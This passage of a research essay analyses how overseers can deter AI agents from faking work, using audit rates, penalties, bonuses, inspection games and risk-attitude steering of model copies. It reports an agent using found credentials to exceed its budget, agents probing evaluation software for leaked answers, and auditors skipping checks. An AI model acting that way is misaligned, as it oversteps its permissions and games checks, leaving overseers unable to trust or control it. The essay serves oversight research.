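This condition covers all risk-seekers because a higher t reduces the value of faking faster than the value of honest work, and a lower t makes the penalty matter. In the running example, the penalty has to be 10 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 30 and the bonus 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. At these values, the most tempted agents are indifferent between faking and honest work, so an overseer should set both slightly higher.

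Buchak's Bob, who weights a chance p as p², also works honestly under this scheme. He values honest work at 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 and faking at −30 + 0.64 × 40 = −4.4.

| Catch probability | Penalty | Bonus | Average bonus per honest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An overseer who knows more about the agent can use a smaller penalty and bonus. At a catch probability of 0.2, a penalty of 20 and a bonus of 24 are enough for every CARA agent. They fail for the simple agent that has no use for more than 10, because it values honest work at 2 and faking at 8 − 4 = 4. An overseer who doesn't know the shape of the agent's utility curve needs the full penalty of 30 and bonus of 40.

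### Who still fakes

Some agents are neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking. Suppose the coding agent needs 5 units of computing time to finish another job and cares about nothing else. Faking gives it an 80% chance of getting enough. Honest work gives it a 20% chance, because it gets enough only if the overseer audits. Raising the bonus or the penalty does not change either probability, so the agent fakes.

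The same can happen when each extra unit of gain or loss matters less to the agent than the last. Suppose an agent values a gain of x at 1 − e^(−0.1x) and a loss of x at minus that amount. Honest work can then never be worth more than 0.2 to it, however large the bonus, and faking is always worth at least 0.8 × 0.632 − 0.2 = 0.31, however large the penalty. If the agent also weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as prospect theory suggests people do, a penalty of 30 would cut the value of faking to 0.08, and a bonus of 40 would make honest work worth 0.20.

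To deter every agent that prefers more to less, honest work has to stochastically dominate faking. Honest work never ends below 0, so only the levels above 0 are in doubt. For any level between 0 and g, honest work gets there with probability p and faking with probability 1 − p. Dominance therefore requires

p ≥ 1/2 and B ≥ g.

In the running example, the overseer would have to audit half of the work and pay a bonus of at least 10, but would need no penalty beyond taking back the gain from faking. If the audit rate is exactly one half and the bonus is exactly 10, honest work and faking are the same gamble, so the audit rate should be a little higher than one half.

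The overseer cannot get around the one-half rule by also rewarding work that nobody audits, because it cannot tell unaudited honest work from an undetected fake and has to pay the same for both. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents a scheme that pays people for comparing items and gets dominance from a different source of information, the other participants' answers. On real data, the payments for truthful answers dominated the payments for random ones, provided that the other participants were truthful. An overseer with only one agent has no other agents' answers to compare.

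### Rewards in the theory of audits

In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png analysed a government that wants to redistribute income but has to pay to observe what anyone earns. They found that, in very general circumstances, it should audit some tax returns at random and reward the people whose returns prove truthful. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that checks claims.

Suppose the overseer audits one task in five and pays the coding agent 8 for every task unless an audit finds a fake. An agent that fakes everything still collects 8 on four tasks in five. If the overseer instead pays 40 for each clean audit, honest work still earns 8 on average, but fakes earn nothing from the overseer. The drawback is that an honest agent's pay becomes risky, because it depends on which tasks are audited. With a small bonus, even a cautious agent loses almost nothing from the added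 risk, so some reward for passing an audit is nearly always worth having.

A result from auction theory pulls the other way. Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, considered auctions and similar schemes that involve chance and in which honesty pays best on average. They proved that the organiser can always adjust the payments so that honesty is also best for every risk-averse participant, without knowing anyone's utility curve and without changing who receives what. The organiser acts as an insurer:

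1. It calculates the average payoff that a participant would get if their report were true.
2. It lets chance decide the outcome as before.
3. It then adjusts the payment so that a truthful participant ends up with exactly that average, whatever happened.

A liar gets the same average payoff as before the change, which was never higher than the payoff for honesty, but usually bears some risk. Every risk-averse participant therefore prefers to be honest, as in the original running example.

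Dughmi and Peres acknowledge that this insurance does not deter risk-seekers, who may like the gamble that lying offers. They add that the organiser must be able to calculate the average payoff, which an overseer who does not know the outside gain would struggle to do, and that payments may have to go in both directions. The passed-check bonus makes honest pay uncertain so that it appeals to risk-seekers, and the penalty then has to keep cautious agents honest.

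Much of the work on audits considers only penalties. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, for example, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) calculate the best audit rates for a benefits agency or a bank whose applicants may lie. In their model, applicants maximise their average payoff, and those who pass an audit get nothing extra. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) comes closer to a bonus for passing a check. It considers schemes that reward people according to a trusted check when there is one and pay a constant amount otherwise. It finds that scoring the unchecked reports against other people's reports works worse than paying a constant amount for them.

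### Laboratory tests of rewards for honest taxpayers

In 1992 Alm, Jackson and McKee tested four rewards for honest taxpayers, including a small fixed payment and a lottery ticket with the same average value. All four raised compliance, and the fixed payment and lottery ticket raised it most. Bazart and Pickhardt, in *Fighting Income Tax Evasion with Positive Rewards*, also found that the chance of a lottery prize made people significantly more honest, with a stronger effect among men. But adding a reward makes honesty pay better on average, so these results do not show whether a reward works better than a penalty of equal average value.

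To separate the two, Kastlunger, Muehlbacher and colleagues (2011), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, had 86 students in Trento declare an income of 1,000 units in each of 60 rounds, with a tax of 200 and a 15% chance of an audit. They lowered the fine as they raised the reward for a completely honest return, so evading the whole tax always paid 80 more on average than honesty.

| Reward after a clean audit | Fine, as a multiple of the evaded tax | Average tax paid |
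|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 120 |
| 200 | 2 | 111 |
| 400 | 1 | 138 |

The differences in tax paid were not statistically significant, but students who could earn a reward more often declared either all of their income or none of it. This was a sensible response to the rules, because hiding even a little income forfeited the whole reward, and the lower fine made it cheaper to hide the rest. An overseer that wants to discourage small lapses as well as large ones could pay part of the bonus for work with minor faults.

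Theory predicts that replacing fines with rewards will make risk-averse people evade more and risk-seekers evade less. This experiment is a weak test of that prediction, partly because the groups were small. Kastlunger and colleagues also paid the students by rank, from €15 for the three highest earners in a session to €5 for the three lowest, which could encourage even cautious students to gamble.

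Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues used fines to pay for rewards in *A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance*. They put 162 students into groups of nine. Each student either kept £10 or gave it up as tax, and the computer then audited three members of each group. Fines were £0, £3 or £6. In some groups the fines went only to audited students who had paid, and in others they went to everyone who had not been caught evading.

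Giving the fines to students who were audited and found honest raised compliance by about 11 percentage points when each tax payment also gave every group member £2, but made no difference when tax payments benefited nobody. A token reward of 5 pence had no effect either, which suggests that students were not just reacting to being thanked. But compliance was also higher in the reward groups when the fine was zero and there was nothing to hand out, so money cannot fully explain the result. Students in those groups expected more of the others to pay, which seems to have encouraged them to pay too.

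The guarantee derived above would not hold if the overseer funded bonuses from fines. If every agent works honestly, there are no fines and so no bonuses, and without bonuses the risk-seeking agents have a reason to start faking again.

Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. Fatas and colleagues cite a field experiment in Argentina in which rewards increased property tax payments. In another field experiment, on a church tax in Germany, rewards made honest people pay more and cheaters pay less, with no significant effect overall. *Happy Taxation*, a laboratory study by Brockmann, Genschel and Seelkopf, also found that a small chance of winning a lottery affected men and women differently. These studies provide no single estimate of how much people respond to a bonus, and none of them tested AI agents.

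### Receipt lotteries

The largest programmes of this kind reward shoppers instead of taxpayers. In 2007 the Brazilian state of São Paulo began giving rebates to people who asked for a receipt and had the shop record their taxpayer number on it. They could also get a ticket for a monthly prize draw for every $50 they spent. A website showed which receipts shops had reported and let customers file complaints.

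Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, estimated the effect by comparing retailers, which sell mostly to the public, with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms. The programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Firms also reported higher expenses, but tax revenue net of the rewards still rose by 9.3%. After a firm received its first complaint, it issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue.

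The São Paulo result is good evidence that rewards can improve compliance, but the rewards went to witnesses. In the deterrence condition, they raised p, the chance of catching a shop that hid its sales, and left B, the bonus for honest shops, at zero.

The prize draw seems to have been especially effective. Naritomi found that, for at least six months, people who won as little as $5 asked for receipts more often than people who had the same odds but did not win. *Enlisting Consumers in Tax Enforcement* (Naritomi, Nyamdavaa and Campbell, 2025) reviewed programmes in 44 countries and found that lotteries were the most common reward. It suggests that a ticket can be worth more to people than its average payout, either because they enjoy gambling or overestimate their chances.

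An overseer could use the same effect on a risk-seeking agent through a prize draw, paying 80 after half of the clean audits instead of 40 after all of them. The average bonus stays at 8, but the value of honest work to the risk-seeking agent in the table rises from 16.5 to 37.0. For the risk-averse agent it falls from 3.8 to 2.1, and the penalty that covers all risk-averse agents rises from 30 to 35. The draw therefore makes sense only if the overseer is fairly sure that the agent likes risk.

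Unlike some other programmes, Uruguay's rebates for paying electronically did not improve compliance, because the shops that accepted cards were already the more honest ones and electronic payments were a small share of sales.

### What a bonus costs

A bonus costs the overseer most when every agent is honest, whereas a fine that deters everyone costs little because nobody has to pay it. The smallest bonus that covers all risk-seekers costs p × B = (1 − p) × g per honest task, which is what an agent would have gained on average by faking. With 100 honest tasks and a catch probability of 0.2, the overseer pays on average 20 bonuses of 40, or 800 in total.

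Auditing half of the tasks would take 50 bonuses of 10, or 500 in total. The extra 30 audits therefore save more than they cost if each costs less than 10, the gain from one fake. In that case, the scheme that deters every kind of agent is also the cheapest in the table of penalties and bonuses.

São Paulo had a similar problem. It could not tell which sales shops would have reported anyway, so it had to reward those too. If the state had refunded 30% of the tax on every sale, tax revenue would have had to rise by 43% for it to break even. Revenue rose by less than that, but the state still made a net gain, probably because many customers never claimed their refunds.

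The overseer can recover some of the cost by cutting the agent's basic pay. But the risk-averse agent in the table values an average bonus of 8 at only 3.8, so if its pay falls by the full 8, it may turn down the job.

A bonus also gives honest agents a reason to seek out audits. If the overseer inspects code that the agent flags as doubtful, an agent with good code should flag all of it and collect 40 each time. The simulated agent of Zhang and colleagues exaggerated influences for the same reason. With a bonus of B for each checked influence, the agent gains from any rating below √B on an influence that had no effect, because the penalty is only the square of the rating, and higher ratings attract more checks. The agent settled on a rating of about 0.39 for such influences. The overseer should therefore give bonuses only for passing audits that it chose at random, not for passing inspections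 that the agent prompted.

Agents could also increase their chances of a bonus by splitting up their work. Some receipt lotteries gave one ticket per receipt, whatever its value, which encouraged shoppers to divide a purchase into several. Some countries responded by setting a minimum receipt value, and São Paulo tied the number of tickets to the amount spent. An overseer can scale the bonus to the size of the task.

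A more serious problem is that if inspections miss some fakes, some cheaters will pass the audit and collect the reward. Fatas and colleagues raise this objection to their own scheme. Suppose the overseer audits 40% of tasks and detects half of the fakes. The catch probability is still 0.2, but a fake now also has a 20% chance of passing an audit and earning the agent both the gain and the bonus. A CARA risk-seeker with a coefficient above ln(2) / 10 = 0.069 will then fake however large the bonus is, because a larger bonus also increases the payoff from a fake that passes an audit. A second, independent inspection before each bonus payment would raise that threshold to 0.139.

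Finally, the agent may aim to pass the check rather than do the work well. *CheatBench* (2026) cites several cases in which AI agents pursued a high score instead of the result that people wanted. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, found agents probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes this danger as greatest when the agent can predict the check's errors, because it may then earn more by exploiting them. If the check never errs, rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty, and random errors need not change that. A large bonus gives the agent more reason to learn what the check misses.

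### Shrinking, delaying and taking back the gain

Both the penalty and the bonus are proportional to the outside gain. If the overseer can cut the gain from 10 to 5, the penalty falls from 30 to 15, the bonus from 40 to 20, and the average cost per honest task from 8 to 4. If the overseer can remove the gain entirely, no agent has a reason to fake, including the agent that only wants to reach a target. Removing the gain is the only remedy that works for every agent without auditing half of the work.

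Many outside gains exist only because of how a system is set up. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 had a limited budget for a research task and was allowed to use only itself as a teacher for the model it was training. It found the credentials for its own model in its working environment, discovered that requests made with them did not count towards the budget, and used them to send requests to about 14 models. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about $0.06. If the credentials had worked for only one model and every request had counted towards the budget, most of the gain would have disappeared, and nobody would have needed to know Opus 5's attitude to risk.

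Delaying payment gives faults time to appear. Suppose 30% of the fakes that escape an audit reveal themselves within a month, for example because the program crashes in use. If the overseer waits a month before settling up, the catch probability rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The chance of earning the bonus is still only q = 0.2, because a program that hasn't crashed may still be a fake. With separate values for p and q, the conditions become

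f ≥ g × (1 − p − q) / p and B ≥ g × (1 − p) / q,

which lowers the penalty from 30 to 8.2 and the bonus from 40 to 28. The agent still enjoys the outside gain straight away, however, and it has to care about what happens a month later. If it values a delayed unit at 0.8 of an immediate one, the bonus has to be 35. An agent that cares only about the current conversation will ignore both the bonus and the penalty.

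If the overseer takes back the gain from a detected fake, any further penalty counts in full. Real fines often work this way. Das and colleagues cite Virginia, where drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. China's fines for unlicensed exports are five to ten times the illicit turnover, which more than cancels the gain. An overseer can delete a stolen file or revoke access, but cannot recover computing time the agent has already used. If it can neither recover the gain nor charge for it, the agent keeps the 10 it gains from faking even when caught, and no bonus can deter the risk-averse agent in the table unless the overseer audits more than 39% of the work.

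## Keeping the auditor checking

Every scheme so far assumes that the overseer audits as often as it says. An agent has reason to doubt this, because once all the work is honest, each check takes time and finds nothing, so whoever does the checking is tempted to skip it. An agent that expects this has a reason to start faking again. The problem is worse if the overseer leaves the checks to a separate auditor (such as an employee or another AI model) that has its own incentives.

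### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple version in which an offender and an inspector choose at the same time. In the running example, the agent ends up with 10 if it fakes and nobody checks, −40 if it fakes and the auditor checks, and 0 if it works honestly. Suppose the auditor loses 2 for each check and gains 10 for each fake it finds.

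No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the agent is always honest, the auditor stops checking, so the agent starts faking, so the auditor starts checking again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

- The agent is indifferent when 10 − 50 × (audit rate) = 0, so the audit rate is 20%.
- The auditor is indifferent when 10 × (share of fakes) − 2 = 0, so the share of fakes is also 20%. The two rates match only by coincidence.

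If the agent loses 100 when caught instead of 50, only the first equation changes. The audit rate halves to 10%, but the share of fakes stays at 20%, so the larger penalty reduces the need for audits without preventing any fakes. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument well known around 1990. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls it the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

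The agent's attitude to risk also changes the audit rate but not how often work is faked. With a fine of 40, the audit rate settles at 6% for the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05 and at 43% for the corresponding risk-seeker, but both fake 20% of the time. If the auditor faces equal numbers of risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents and cannot tell them apart, it has to check 43% of the work. The risk-seekers then fake 60% of the time and the others never do, so the overall rate of faking is still 20%.

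### How people and learning programs play

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) introduced a way to test the theory in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker reported two experiments with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds, in which some could steal from another player. The thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check a potential thief and earned 10 for discovering a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest.

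In equilibrium, the larger penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, it reduced both, with a stronger effect on theft. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the fall in theft if the players were in equilibrium, because the inspectors' costs and rewards did not change. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not strategic enough to reach the equilibrium.

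In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) found an even larger departure from the theory. They put 675 participants in groups of three. One member decided whether to take money intended for a charity, and another, the enforcer, chose a chance of detection between 25% and 85%, with higher chances costing more. When somebody had deliberately chosen a higher penalty, enforcers monitored more, not less. When a computer had drawn the penalty at random, its size made no clear difference to monitoring. The enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone, so they may have wanted to protect the charity. An auditor that cares only about its pay could behave quite differently.

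Potential offenders in the same experiment did not expect more monitoring when penalties were higher. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a large fine to make agents expect frequent audits, and has to tell them the audit rate separately.

Programs that learn by trial and error may never settle at the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large groups, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. In small groups, chance eventually eliminates one of the options, and high penalties make it more likely that crime disappears. Penalties only slightly above the gain from crime also work well, while intermediate penalties are the most likely to leave everyone a criminal. These results depend on pure imitation,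 under which an option that nobody uses can never return, whereas an AI agent can rediscover cheating at any time.

### One model solves and another audits

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to a pair of language models. A solver produces an answer, which is either aligned (what the overseer wants) or misaligned, and an auditor decides whether to challenge it. The solver gets some benefit from misaligned answers, and loses a "penalty gap", the difference between its reward for passing and its reward when caught. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays a cost for each audit, and pays a further cost if the answer turns out to be fine. In equilibrium,

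share of aligned answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost),

audit rate = benefit from misalignment / penalty gap.

Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 2 and a false alarm costs 6. The aligned share is then (10 − 2) / (10 + 6) = 50%. If the solver's benefit is 10 and the penalty gap is 50, the audit rate is 20%, as in the running example. Changing one payoff at a time gives:

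| Change | Aligned answers | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty gap of 100 instead of 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Audit cost of 1 instead of 2 | 56% | 20% |
| No false-alarm cost | 80% | 20% |
| Catch reward of 100 instead of 10 | 92% | 20% |

To get more aligned answers, the overseer has to change what the auditor earns. Even then, some misalignment always remains, because without it the auditor would have nothing to catch.

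The formulas assume that both models maximise their average payoff. If the auditor is risk-averse, the solver can give misaligned answers more often without being audited. Auditing brings a gain of 8 if the answer is misaligned and a loss of 8 if it is aligned, so an auditor with a CARA coefficient of 0.05 checks only when at least 60% of answers are misaligned. A risk-seeking auditor with a coefficient of −0.05 checks when at least 40% of answers are misaligned.

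### Adjusting the rewards during training

Because learning models do not converge to this equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues kept changing the rewards during training. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or stayed silent. A set of reliable tests then established whether the program worked.

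The researchers prepared eight sets of rewards. For example, some encouraged the solver to decline, and others penalised the auditor more for missing bugs. Training ran for 80 rounds, each using one set. After each round, the researchers scored the pair on separate problems. Scores ranged from 1, for a correct program that the auditor left alone, to −1, for a faulty program that it missed. An algorithm used these scores to choose the next set, favouring sets that had recently led to high scores but still trying the others.

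The researchers compared this with three kinds of training that never changed the rewards. The table shows the hallucination rate, their term for the share of all responses to held-out problems that were faulty programs.

| Training | Faulty programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, one detailed set of rewards | 59.8% |
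| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The final rate was 52% lower than that of the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% under the simple rewards.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining tasks it would probably have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt the held-out problems it had declined, 86% of its programs were faulty, compared with 58% across all problems. On LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the model trained with simple rewards.

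It is also unclear how much the algorithm's choices mattered. The algorithm used each set of rewards 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of the sets' values were almost identical. Rotating the sets at random might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this. They also trained only one pair of models with each main method.

In the run with one detailed set of rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time at one point partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left less to catch, but that cannot be the whole explanation because about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still faulty at the end. The rewards also made silence safe. The auditor lost nothing by staying silent about a faulty program, but it lost 2 points for an invalid test, twice what it gained for a catch.

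The experiment does not test agents with different attitudes to risk. Both models learned from average reward, and nobody measured or varied how either of them treats gambles. The experiment also does not test an audit rate fixed in advance, which is the more direct way to solve the problem.

### Committing to an audit rate

The larger penalty fails in the inspection game because the auditor responds by checking less. The auditor can't do this if the overseer fixes the audit rate first and cannot change it later, an arrangement that *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In the running example, an auditor who is free to choose checks 20% of tasks, and a risk-neutral agent fakes 20% of its work. If the overseer commits to auditing 21%, the agent fakes none.

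Das and colleagues analyse commitment for agencies that pay benefits. In one of their examples, applicants are entitled to either 1 or 2 units, and anyone who falsely claims 2 loses 4 if audited. For an applicant entitled to 1, lying is worth 2 − 4p, where p is the audit rate for claims of 2, and honesty is worth 1, so the two are equal when p is one quarter. As the audit rate rises past one quarter, all these applicants switch from lying to honesty, and the agency's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9. At exactly one quarter they could do either, so the agency should audit slightly more often.

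Larger penalties are useful again when the auditor can commit to its audit policy. Das and colleagues prove that Becker's approach of auditing less and penalizing more then works for their applicants, who care only about average outcomes. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, letting the audit rate depend on the overall pattern of claims brings no further benefit.

Each attitude to risk has a different threshold, so when the agent's attitude is unknown, the best audit rate depends on how likely each attitude is and how much harm a fake does. Suppose the three agents above, with thresholds of 6%, 20% and 43%, are equally likely. Raising the rate from 20% to 43% adds 0.23 audits per task and prevents a fake one time in three. This is worthwhile if a fake costs the overseer more than about 0.7 times as much as an audit. If only one agent in 50 is risk-seeking, a fake has to cost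 more than about 11 times as much as an audit.

Setting the audit rate too low is also worse than setting it too high, because a rate slightly below an agent's threshold doesn't deter that agent at all, while a rate slightly above it wastes only a few audits. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, criticise the usual assumption that attackers are risk-neutral, since studies suggest that some, such as terrorist groups, are risk-averse. An attacker's caution can hurt a defender with several targets to protect, because a cautious attacker may avoid the most valuable target and choose a poorly guarded one that a risk-neutral attacker would ignore.

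The audit rate needs a wider margin when the agent learns it from experience. If the true rate is 21%, an agent that watches 50 tasks will see an audit rate of 20% or less about half the time. At a true rate of 30%, this happens only 8% of the time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) tested this in simulated security games, where an attacker sees a limited number of the defender's moves. The commitment that would be ideal against a perfectly informed attacker did very badly on average, while one with some room for error came close to the ideal payoff.

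The agent also has to believe that the overseer will keep its commitment to audit. The overseer can have software draw the tasks to audit and start the checks, set aside the budget in advance, and give the agent a record of past audits that nobody can alter. These measures ensure that checks happen, but not that the auditor does them carefully.

### Paying the auditor

Paying an auditor for each catch does little to encourage careful checks, because the number of catches is a poor measure of effort. An auditor that checks 5% of the work when 40% is fake catches two fakes per 100 tasks, and so does one that checks 40% when 5% is fake. If the overseer sees only the catches, it pays both the same, although the first checks far less of the work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses this situation and finds that a larger expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest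 level of monitoring that the overseer can get the auditor to maintain.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about auditors of AI companies. In its model, an auditor can pay 1 for good tools that detect unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they face, and many behave safely only if it is a good one. With a bounty of 1.2 per catch, a good auditor deters these companies, catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent on tools. A bad auditor breaks even, so good auditors disappear.

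Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time and taking the payment back if they miss unsafe behaviour that is later discovered. With the same payment of 1.2, the good auditor now earns 0.2. The bad one still earns 0, because companies misbehave and it loses its payment. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, this scheme led many auditors to invest in good tools where unsafe behaviour was a serious danger. Adding a bounty weakened the effect.

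This result seems to conflict with the inspection game, in which a larger catch reward reduces misbehaviour. In that game, however, the agent cannot see whether the auditor will check. Bova et al.'s companies see how good the auditor is before they act, so a good auditor deters the violations that would have paid for its tools.

Taking payments back has a weakness too. If all companies become safe regardless of the auditor, a bad auditor misses nothing and keeps the full 1.2, while a good one earns only 0.2. Auditors then become careless, and unsafe behaviour can return. The scheme also needs someone to discover the misses. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every answer the auditor flags, and a random share of the rest, to a more reliable judge, which could be a person or a more expensive procedure. The solver and the auditor would not know which unflagged answers the judge will see.

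Even this gives the auditor little reason to look when the agent never misbehaves, since there is nothing to miss. The overseer can solve this by planting fake violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman that occasional, deliberately arranged violations can keep a monitor honest. Suppose a careful check costs the auditor 2, the overseer plants a fake in 5% of the tasks it assigns for checking, and the penalty for each miss is 50. Skipping a check then saves the auditor 2 but loses it 2.5 on average, so a risk-neutral auditor does the work even if the agent is always honest. The fakes have to look like ordinary work, or the auditor will check only the fakes.

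The auditor's attitude to risk matters as much as the agent's. For a risk-seeking auditor with a coefficient of 0.05, a 5% chance of losing 50 is only as bad as a sure loss of 0.9, so it skips the check and saves 2. However large the penalty for missing a fake, this auditor will skip the check unless the overseer plants fakes in more than 9.5% of the assigned tasks. With a penalty of 50, planting them in 12% is enough.

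## Changing the AI's attitude to risk

So far the overseer has had to work with whatever attitude to risk the agent has. An overseer who can alter the model can also make copies with different attitudes and find out which of them an audit scheme fails to deter, or train a particular attitude into the model that will do the work.

### Stress-testing a scheme with altered copies

Suppose the overseer plans to catch 30% of fakes and fine the coding agent 40 for each, and an undetected fake gains the agent 10. Under the deterrence condition, the scheme should deter CARA risk-seekers only if their coefficient is at most about 0.023. In the token test, that coefficient corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about 11.1 tokens for a 50% chance of 20. The overseer can check this prediction by making copies of the agent with certainty equivalents from 7 to 13 tokens and giving each a chance to fake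 a test in a sealed environment.

If the copies start faking at about 11 tokens, the calculation was right. If a copy already fakes at 10.5, the scheme is weaker than the overseer thought, perhaps because an undetected fake is worth about 13 to the agent instead of 10. A stress test can therefore reveal a mistake about the payoffs, which measuring the agent's attitude to risk would not reveal.

It is difficult to change only a copy's attitude to risk. Researchers have tried to do this with instructions, changes to the model's internal activity and further training.

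### Telling a copy to like or dislike risk

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave instructions of this kind to four older models, including GPT-4o, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the others do. Bidding less can lose the item at a price worth paying, and bidding more can mean paying too much. A bidder's attitude to risk should therefore make no difference to the bid.

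When the researchers told the models to be risk-averse, the share of their written plans that mentioned risk rose from 29% to 99%, and the average error in their bids rose from $3.20 to $4.71, for items worth up to $49. A real dislike of risk could not explain the worse bids, so the models may have been acting out a stereotype of a cautious bidder. The increase in error was not significant in a stricter check that treated each model as a single observation. Telling the models to be risk-seeking raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66% but hardly changed the bids. That result is harder to interpret, because a genuine risk-seeker would not have changed its bids either.

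An instructed copy may therefore behave differently from an agent that really has the attitude. It might also take an instruction to enjoy risk as permission to cheat. The overseer can test for both problems:

1. Offer the copy some choices in which one option dominates the other. If it picks the worse option, its behaviour does not come from an attitude to risk, and the overseer should discard it.
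2. Run the copy with a check on every task, so that faking brings a certain loss of 40. A copy that was faking because it liked the gamble will stop. One that carries on has some other motive.

### Steering a copy from the inside

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model is running, which changes its behaviour without retraining it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, made a vector for risk in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google:

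1. They had the model choose between two random gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, set a new one against it, and repeated this 3,000 times. The gambles that the model kept choosing gave them a map of its preferences.
2. They asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations.
3. They used a statistical regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted the preferences. The weights in that combination became the steering vector.

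Adding the vector made the model gamble more, and subtracting it made the model gamble less. The test choices included an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and the same amounts as losses. A vector fitted to certainty equivalents from the model's own answers also changed how much it gambled. A simpler vector, based on the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect on the model's choices.

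Steering has side effects that matter for a stress test. When the researchers steered the model towards risk, it also played down some wrongdoing, describing the theft of a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A steered copy might therefore fake a test because it judges faking to be less wrong or underestimates the danger of being caught. The results also depended heavily on which layer the researchers changed. Finally, steering requires access to the model's internals, which overseers who rent a model from its developer usually lack.

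### Building an adjustable setting into a model

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose caution a user can adjust. The setting is the share of worst outcomes that counts. At 0.2, training improves the average of the worst fifth of the model's answers, and at 1 it improves the average of all of them. In the original running example, faking ends at −40 with probability 0.2 and at 10 otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes averages

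(0.2 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −10.

An agent with a setting of 0.5 would therefore value faking at −10 and work honestly, while one with a setting of 1 would value faking at 0.

The researchers trained the model at five settings and tested it at four others in between. On a test of harmful answers, it scored 8.54 at a setting of 0.2, close to the 8.58 scored by a model trained only for that setting. An untrained model that was just given the setting in its prompt scored 0.98. Training clearly worked better than prompting here, but the main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

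This method is not yet suitable for stress-testing an audit scheme. The setting controls how strongly the model avoids its own worst answers, as judged by a grader, not how it treats gambles over its own gains. It also ranges only from cautious to neutral. In principle, a developer could train a risk-seeking copy on the best share of outcomes instead. An agent that considered only the best half of outcomes would value faking at 10 and ignore the fine.

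Ordinary fine-tuning on example choices may be enough to change an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought cites an experiment in which 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. A similar number of examples with the opposite answers should produce a risk-seeking copy.

### Motives that no copy has

A set of copies tests a scheme only against the kinds of attitude that the copies have. In the running example, a penalty of 20 and a passed-check bonus of 24 deter every CARA agent but not an agent that has no use for more than 10 units. Testing only copies that follow the CARA formula would not reveal this weakness, so the overseer should also include some that only want to reach a target, such as a fixed amount of computing time.

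### Training AIs to be cautious about resources

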